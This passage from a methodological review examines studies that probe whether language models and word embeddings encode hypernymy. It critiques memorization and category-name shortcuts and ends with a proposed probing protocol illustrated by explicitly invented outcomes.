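### Language models fine-tuned on taxonomies

Since 2024, researchers have also trained large language models directly on taxonomies. In *Large Language Models for Creation, Enrichment and Evaluation of Taxonomic Graphs* (2025), Moskvoretskii, Nikishina and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on WordNet. They report that their model, TaxoLLaMA, had the best published results on 11 of 16 tasks and came second on four more. It can generate hypernyms for a given word, and its confidence in a given pair indicates whether the relation holds.

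Generating hypernyms is a harder test of the relation than classifying BLESS pairs. An additive classifier ranks the candidates in the same order for every word, so it would give the same list for *tiger* and *submarine*. A model that generates the right hypernyms for both must use the input word. It may still succeed partly by favouring common categories, and scoring a fixed list of the most frequent hypernyms would show how well that strategy works alone.

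It is less clear whether the test words are new. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that no word in their test set appears in the training set for any of four tasks, which include predicting hypernyms and inserting a word between two others. But their detailed rules guarantee less, because when the task is to predict a hypernym, they track only the hyponym, so the correct answer may have appeared in training. Their published procedure also compares each new item with the training set but not the test set, so as written it would not stop a later training item from reusing a test word. For comparisons on existing benchmarks, they trained a separate version on 36,775 hypernym pairs instead of 44,772, leaving out pairs that overlapped with the benchmarks' test words.

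Two other studies from 2025 kept the test terms out of training. Rodriguez and colleagues also kept out all of the terms' hypernyms, while Sadkovskii and colleagues left some in.

These precautions apply only to fine-tuning. A language model's pretraining text usually includes both words in a test pair, often in the same sentence, and may include their WordNet entries. A lexical split therefore tests whether the effects of fine-tuning carry over to other words, not whether the model can relate words it was never trained on.

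## Probes of hierarchy in language models

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal vectors without changing the model. To find out whether a model encodes hierarchy, researchers usually train a probe on hypernym pairs from WordNet and test it on other WordNet pairs. If the probe scores well, they conclude that the model's representation encodes the hierarchy.

A probe can score well on held-out pairs for the same three reasons as a classifier trained on word embeddings. It may have memorized particular words, learned to recognize category names, or learned the hypernymy relation itself. Any of these would work on the held-out pairs, because they come from the same taxonomy as the training pairs and share the same broad hypernyms. To distinguish the three, researchers need to test the probe on new vocabulary and on pairs that the taxonomy does not contain, such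 as (banana, vehicle).

### How far one word goes

In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) trained a probe on static word embeddings to decide which of two words is the hypernym. They used direct hypernym pairs from WordNet and included each pair in both orders, which gave 493,494 examples. The probe was a small neural network that took the two concatenated vectors as input. They kept the test pairs out of training, but words from those pairs could still appear in training pairs.

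The metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the probe scores a random example with the hypernym first above a random one with the hypernym second. Guessing gives an AUC of .5.

| Embeddings | Both words | Half of each word's vector | One word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, news text | .916 | .893 | .850 |
| GloVe, web text | .933 | .912 to .918 | .852 |

A probe given the vector of only one word in a pair scored .85. Klubička and Kelleher suspected that it had picked up how often words serve as hypernyms in WordNet. But a probe given half of each word's vector scored higher, even though its input had the same number of coordinates. They concluded that the probe given both words infers the relationship between them.

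Scoring each word's generality separately could explain the whole gain from giving the probe both words, even if the probe detects no relationship between them. *Dog* is a hypernym of *poodle* and a hyponym of *animal*, so its role is unclear until one sees the other word, but comparing how general the two words are shows which is the hypernym. Suppose the probe gives every word a generality score, the scores of hypernyms and of hyponyms follow bell curves of equal width, and the two scores in a pair are otherwise independent. A one-word AUC of .85 then means that the centres of the curves are 1.47 standard deviations apart. Subtracting one word's score from the other's would raise the AUC to .93, about what Klubička and Kelleher measured with both words.

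Their random-vector baseline scored .50, even though the training and test sets shared words. As with the random baseline of Santus and colleagues, this suggests that they drew new random numbers for every example. If so, the baseline did not test memorization.

### Control tasks

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task, a direct measure of memorization. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes and applies it. The researcher keeps the vectors but gives every distinct word an arbitrary label, drawn at random with the same frequencies as the real labels. A second probe of the same kind then learns these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with meaning, the second probe can beat chance on test examples only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the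 second probe's score.

For hypernymy, a control task could label each second word by coin toss, so that every pair ending in *animal* might be positive and every pair ending in *vehicle* negative, whatever the first word. If the real probe has an accuracy of .90 and the control probe .85, selectivity is only .05, and memorization could account for most of the real probe's accuracy. If the control probe's accuracy is .55, memorization could not account for that much.

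The researcher has to assign a random label to each second word rather than to each pair. If each pair had its own random label, a control probe would score at chance on new pairs, and selectivity would look high even for a probe that had only memorized second words.

The random-vector baseline pairs the real labels with meaningless vectors, and a control task pairs the real vectors with arbitrary labels. A probe that recognizes category names passes both checks with high selectivity, because it fails on random vectors and can only memorize arbitrary labels.

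Wang and colleagues used control tasks to study when Pythia, a family of small language models, acquires twelve properties of words and phrases, not including hypernymy. In seven of the tasks, such as predicting a word's part of speech, the training and test sets share words. Memorizing those words improves a probe's accuracy, and selectivity subtracts that improvement.

In the other five tasks, a probe predicts a statistic of a word, a two-word sequence or a three-word sequence, such as the PMI of two neighbouring words. Wang and colleagues ensured that memorizing the values of training items could not help on the test set. They assigned 80% of the distinct items to training and the rest to testing, so no item occurred in both, and they drew the arbitrary control values separately for each set.

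For single words, this amounts to a lexical split. For sequences, it is closer to a random split of hypernym pairs, because Wang and colleagues kept only test sequences whose parts had occurred in training. Of 1,035 held-out two-word sequences, 451 met that condition. A probe could not have memorized the PMI of these sequences, but it could have learned that one of the words in a sequence usually has a high PMI with its neighbours.

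These tasks also show how a score can mix what one word predicts with what only the pair predicts. The log probability of a word w₂ after a word w₁ splits into two parts:

log P(w₂ | w₁) = log P(w₂) + PMI(w₁, w₂).

The first term, log P(w₂), depends on w₂ alone. In Pythia-1B, the best probe explained 89% of the variance in log P(w₂), 63% in PMI and 82% in their sum. The 82% alone would overstate how well the probe recovers the association between two words, which PMI measures. Similarly, a word that looks like a category name can inflate a hypernymy score.

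### Reversing the pairs

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put two words into a neutral sentence, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged the model's vectors over the whole sentence. They then trained a linear probe to classify the pair as synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy, hyponymy or no relation. They took 1,000 pairs of each kind from WordNet and kept the test words out of training. In Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, the probe correctly classified 75% of the hypernym pairs and 84% of the hyponym pairs at its best layers. In Pythia-70M, it correctly classified 54% and 58%. Guessing would give 20%.

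Although the probe is linear, the proof about additive classifiers does not apply here because the language model has already processed both words together. Its vectors may therefore contain the result of comparing them, which the probe only has to extract.

To test direction, Diera and Scherp reversed the hypernym and hyponym pairs and swapped their labels. They also reversed the unrelated pairs, whose label stays the same. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the reversal.

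| Model | Hypernymy | Hyponymy | No relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | .69 → .60 | .67 → .43 | .67 → .64 |
| GPT-2 | .71 → .63 | .74 → .45 | .75 → .71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .88 → .81 | .89 → .65 | .91 → .91 |

The lexical split excludes memorized words. Reversing each pair tests whether a probe detects only that the two words are related, since such a probe would give the same answer in both orders. This test is imperfect because the best layer often differed between the two orders, so the two figures in a cell may come from different probes.

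Like a diff classifier, a probe can pass the reversal test by scoring each word's generality separately, but it would then also accept (poodle, vehicle). Diera and Scherp's unrelated pairs penalize some of these errors, but the words were paired at random rather than by recombining true pairs, so few of the pairs match a narrow word with the wrong category. Their results are consistent with a probe that recognizes broad words and can roughly detect whether two words share a subject. Diera and Scherp don't report a one-word baseline, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from the broad words alone.

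They interpret the larger drop for hyponymy as a bias in the models towards representing hypernymy more robustly. This is hard to assess because the paper labels (dog, animal) as hypernymy in one passage and (animal, dog) as hypernymy in another. The two sets also consist of different WordNet pairs. If one set's words are broader than the other's, each reversed set differs from the probe's training data, which could itself reduce accuracy.

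Diera and Scherp also intervened on the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each relation in Llama, they selected the 256 features with the largest weights in a probe. Adding the hypernymy features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe assigned to hypernymy by 69 percentage points. Deleting them from hypernym pairs changed the probe's answer from correct to wrong for 35% of the pairs. Diera and Scherp stress that these are the probe's answers, not Llama's output. If the probe responds to category names, adding the features of category names would have the same effect, so the intervention doesn't show whether the probe detects hypernymy or only category names.

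### Words from separate sentences

Cao and colleagues took the two words of each pair from different sentences, so the language model never processed them together. Any comparison of the two words must therefore happen in the probe, whose bilinear score xᵀWy can represent it. The words were nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked each word's WordNet sense. The probe classified each pair as having one of six relations or none, and no test noun occurred in training, even in a different form. They also trained a second probe on random vectors and subtracted its score from the first probe's.

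The table gives their results for hypernymy. The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Model and measure | Probe | Random vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, F1 on direct pairs | .49 | .24 | .25 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, share correct in both orders | .25 | .07 | .18 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, F1 on indirect pairs | .55 | .40 | .15 |
| ModernBERT, F1 on direct pairs | .42 | .19 | .23 |
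| ModernBERT, share correct in both orders | .17 | .05 | .12 |
| ModernBERT, F1 on indirect pairs | .46 | .35 | .11 |

These scores are modest. Hypernym pairs make up 28% of the examples, so labelling every example as hypernymy would give an F1 of about .44 on the full data. The measure of direction is stricter than Diera and Scherp's, because a pair counts only if the same probe labels both orders correctly. With LLaMA's vectors, a quarter of the pairs met this criterion.

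Indirect pairs such as (robin, animal) test transitivity, because they follow from (robin, bird) and (bird, animal). Cao and colleagues trained only on direct pairs, arguing that earlier probes, trained on both kinds, could have learned transitivity from examples of it. The indirect test set contains equal numbers of hypernym and hyponym pairs and no unrelated ones, so guessing randomly between the two labels would give an F1 of .50, not far below LLaMA's .55. Even a higher score would not prove much, since any classifier that places words on one line from specific to general is automatically transitive.

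Cao and colleagues subtracted the random-vector score from the probe's score and found that the difference fell as the number of WordNet steps between the words grew. For LLaMA, it was below zero at nine steps. A probe that compared only generality should improve with distance, because *gym* and *object* differ more in generality than *gym* and *building*. The decline suggests that the probe also depends on how similar the words or their contexts are. Cao and colleagues note that distant pairs tend to have dissimilar contexts.

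This is evidence that the probe uses both words, but the bilinear form still leaves room for recognizing category names. Suppose all the vectors share a common part m, so that x = m + x′. Then

xᵀWy = mᵀWy + x′ᵀWy,

and mᵀWy is a score for y alone. Vectors from language models often do have a large common part. A probe trained on y alone would show how much this term could contribute.

Cao and colleagues also removed the word from the model's input or disrupted its context. For LLaMA, removing the word lowered the share of hypernym pairs correct in both orders by .17 on average, while disrupting the context lowered it by .02. The direction of the relation therefore comes almost entirely from the words themselves. This would happen if each noun's vector recorded how general the noun is, but a stored fact about its hypernyms could have the same effect.

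Cao and colleagues review an earlier probe of BERT by Ravichander and colleagues (2020), whose accuracy depended heavily on which words were held out of training. The probe was a network with one hidden layer, tested on 576 pairs from WordNet. Accuracy was above .90 when only the hypernym was new, but below .60, close to chance, when both words were new. Keeping hypernyms out of training was evidently not enough to stop the probe from relying on familiar words. The low score also rules out the claim that this probe had learned either the relation or general features of category names. BERT's vectors may still contain such information, since a different probe or more training pairs might have extracted it.

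### Trees with random labels

Assigning names at random makes memorized words useless, as dividing the vocabulary does. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models small binary trees whose nodes had random numbers as names. The same number may name the root of one tree and a leaf of the next, so learning a typical depth for each number does not help. The models had to write out the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third.

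Dawes and colleagues took the vectors of the numbers in the final answer and reduced them to ten dimensions. They then trained two linear probes:

- The distance probe is a matrix B, chosen so that the length of Bx − By approximates the number of steps between two nodes in the tree.
- The depth probe is a single direction, chosen so that a node's position along it approximates the number of steps from the root.

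Dawes and colleagues trained a distance probe and a depth probe on trees of depth 1 and 2 and tested them on trees of depth 3 and 4. In a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the predicted distances still correlated strongly with the true ones in the middle and later layers. For depth, the correlation was only about .2 to .3. They suggest that a model can represent distance through the relative positions of nearby nodes, whereas representing depth requires a stable reference to the root.

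The order of nodes in the written answer is another possible explanation. On a shortest path, the tree distance between two nodes equals how many places apart they are in the answer. A probe that picked up position in the text would therefore predict distance well, even in deeper trees, but would improve little at predicting depth. Paths that pass through a third node can double back, so position does not always match distance, but it does so often enough that position needs a separate control.

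When they deleted the directions found by the probes from the vectors, the model itself solved fewer of the path problems. This is stronger evidence than an intervention that changes only a probe's decision. Performance fell about as much as when they deleted the six main directions of variation in the model's reasoning text.

The design rules out word memorization, and the test on deeper trees makes it unlikely that the distance probe merely learned the shapes of the training trees. However, the experiment does not test whether a model's vector for *dog* contains anything about *animal*, because the trees are given in the prompt and a number is not a kind of the number above it. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two nodes is higher in the tree. Depth could show this, but it transferred poorly.

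### Hierarchy from co-occurrence

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) looked for hierarchy without training a classifier on relation labels. They derived how word vectors should be arranged if words close together in WordNet also tend to occur together in text, then compared this prediction with real vectors.

They start from a measure of how much more often two words i and j occur together than chance would predict:

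Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

This is close to PMI when the two words co-occur about as often as they would by chance. Nava and Wyart assume that Mᵢⱼ depends only on d, the number of WordNet steps between the words, and that it is positive and shrinks as d grows. In their data, the average Mᵢⱼ falls roughly exponentially with d, and they fit it with f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d). The fitted value is .57 for words one step apart, .17 for two steps and .05 for three.

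The main example is a tree with *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, and then *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish*. Word2vec vectors depend on the eigenvectors of M, which are the patterns of numbers over the words that M only rescales. If a pattern gives +1 to *bird* and *fish* and −1 to *flower* and *tree*, multiplying it by M gives *organism* the value 2f(2) − 2f(2) = 0, because the two branches are equally far from it and cancel. *Bird* gets f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), which is positive, and *flower* gets the negative of that. Multiplying by M therefore keeps the two branches opposite, so M has eigenvectors that separate animals from plants.

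Nava and Wyart prove that for any full binary tree of this kind, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue varies only with depth. The leading eigenvectors that separate branches are ordered from broad distinctions to fine ones, so here *plant* versus *animal* comes before *bird* versus *fish*.

They tested the prediction on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The main directions of the word2vec vectors matched the predicted directions much better than when the vectors were shuffled among the words. The same was true of the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

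This analysis trains no probe on labelled pairs, so there are no labels to memorize. It uses WordNet only to choose the trees and fit the curve. The result is good evidence that word vectors reflect the branches of a taxonomy, and that ordinary co-occurrence is enough to produce this structure. As Nava and Wyart argue, finding such branches in a language model is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchy.

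The fit between M and tree distance is not evidence of a directed is-a relation, because co-occurrence and tree distance are both symmetric, so M gives (dog, animal) and (animal, dog) the same value. Tree distance also does not separate hypernyms from co-hyponyms. *Bird* is two steps from both *organism* and *fish*, so the fitted value is .17 for both pairs.

The eigenvector that varies with depth could give some information about which of two words is broader. For the seven-word tree, its relative values under the fitted curve are 1.03 for *organism*, 1.00 for *plant* and *animal*, and .60 for the four narrowest words. It separates *bird* from *animal* clearly, but hardly separates *animal* from *organism*. Its value for a word is also a property of that word alone, like the generality scores that let a probe pass a reversal test. A classifier might combine depth with closeness in the tree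 to infer that a bird is an animal, but the theory does not imply that a language model does so.

### A protocol for one probe

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a language model's vectors for single nouns encode hypernymy. The data are WordNet pairs, half of them true. The rest are co-hyponyms and random pairs in equal numbers. The probe computes

score(x, y) = u · x + v · y + xᵀWy,

so it can represent the relation as well as the shortcuts. A purely additive probe would be a poor choice, because it would fail on mismatched pairs whatever the vectors contained. The experiment has six steps:

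1. Divide the vocabulary, so that no test word occurs in training, and keep near-synonyms on the same side.
2. Train a second probe on equally many pairs that share words with the test set, with the same mix of labels and negatives. Test both probes on the same pairs.
3. Repeat both runs with one fixed random vector per word.
4. Train a probe on y alone, with the divided vocabulary.
5. Recombine the true test pairs into mismatched pairs and remove any that happen to be true. Keep distant mismatches, such as (banana, vehicle), apart from near ones, such as (robin, mammal).
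6. Reverse the true test pairs.

Suppose a classifier using random vectors has an accuracy of .85 when the training and test sets share words and .50 when the test words are new. Memorization can help only when words are shared. If accuracy on new words were well above .50, the researcher would have to look for an error in the split.

The table gives six invented outcomes for the real vectors. The first three numeric columns are accuracies, and the last four are the shares of pairs that the probe trained without shared words classifies as hypernymy.

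| Outcome | Shared words | New words | Only y, new words | True pairs | Distant mismatches | Near mismatches | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 | .52 | .51 | .55 | .52 | .53 | .50 |
| B | .88 | .80 | .80 | .80 | .76 | .78 | .25 |
| C | .88 | .80 | .74 | .80 | .72 | .70 | .08 |
| D | .76 | .69 | .60 | .80 | .10 | .45 | .75 |
| E | .90 | .85 | .74 | .80 | .08 | .60 | .08 |
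| F | .90 | .85 | .74 | .80 | .05 | .10 | .05 |

In outcome A, the probe works well only on words it saw in training. The size of the training set and the choice of test pairs cannot explain the drop, because both stayed the same. The score of .90 is not evidence about meaning, because random vectors score nearly as high. The researcher can conclude that this probe found nothing that carries over to new words, but the vectors may still contain such information.

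Outcome B supports the claim that the vectors distinguish category names from other nouns, including nouns the probe has never seen. In this outcome, the first word does not improve accuracy, and the probe accepts mismatched pairs almost as often as true ones.

In outcome C, the probe rejects nearly all reversed pairs and gains six points from the first word. The mismatched pairs show that it detects which of the two words is more general, not whether they are related. Many researchers would report the first two results as knowledge of direction.

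In Outcome D, the opposite case, the probe rejects *vehicle* as a hypernym of *banana* but accepts (fruit, banana) almost as readily as (banana, fruit). The vectors contain information about whether two words are related, but the probe has not found which word is the hypernym.

The probe in outcome E would pass every test but one. It rejects reversed pairs and distant mismatches but accepts pairs like (robin, mammal) 60% of the time. A probe that checked whether two words have similar subjects and which is more general would produce this pattern.

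Only outcome F supports the claim that a probe can recover hypernymy from the vectors for words it was not trained on. The near mismatches matter most because they share a subject with the true pairs and have equally general second words. The researcher should repeat the experiment with several divisions of the vocabulary, since a single one may happen to put easy categories in the test set.

Outcomes B to E show what the probe learned from these particular negatives, which did little to train it to reject mismatched or reversed pairs. Before concluding that the vectors lack information about hypernymy, the researcher should add such pairs to the training set as negatives, using only training words, and rerun the tests. If the probe then reaches outcome F, the vectors did contain the information. Otherwise, a more flexible probe might still find it.

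Even outcome F does not show whether the language model uses the information. The researcher could test this by removing the directions that the probe relies on from the model's vectors, then asking the model questions such as whether a robin is a mammal or a bird. If the model uses the information, its answers should get worse, and more so than after removing the same number of random directions.
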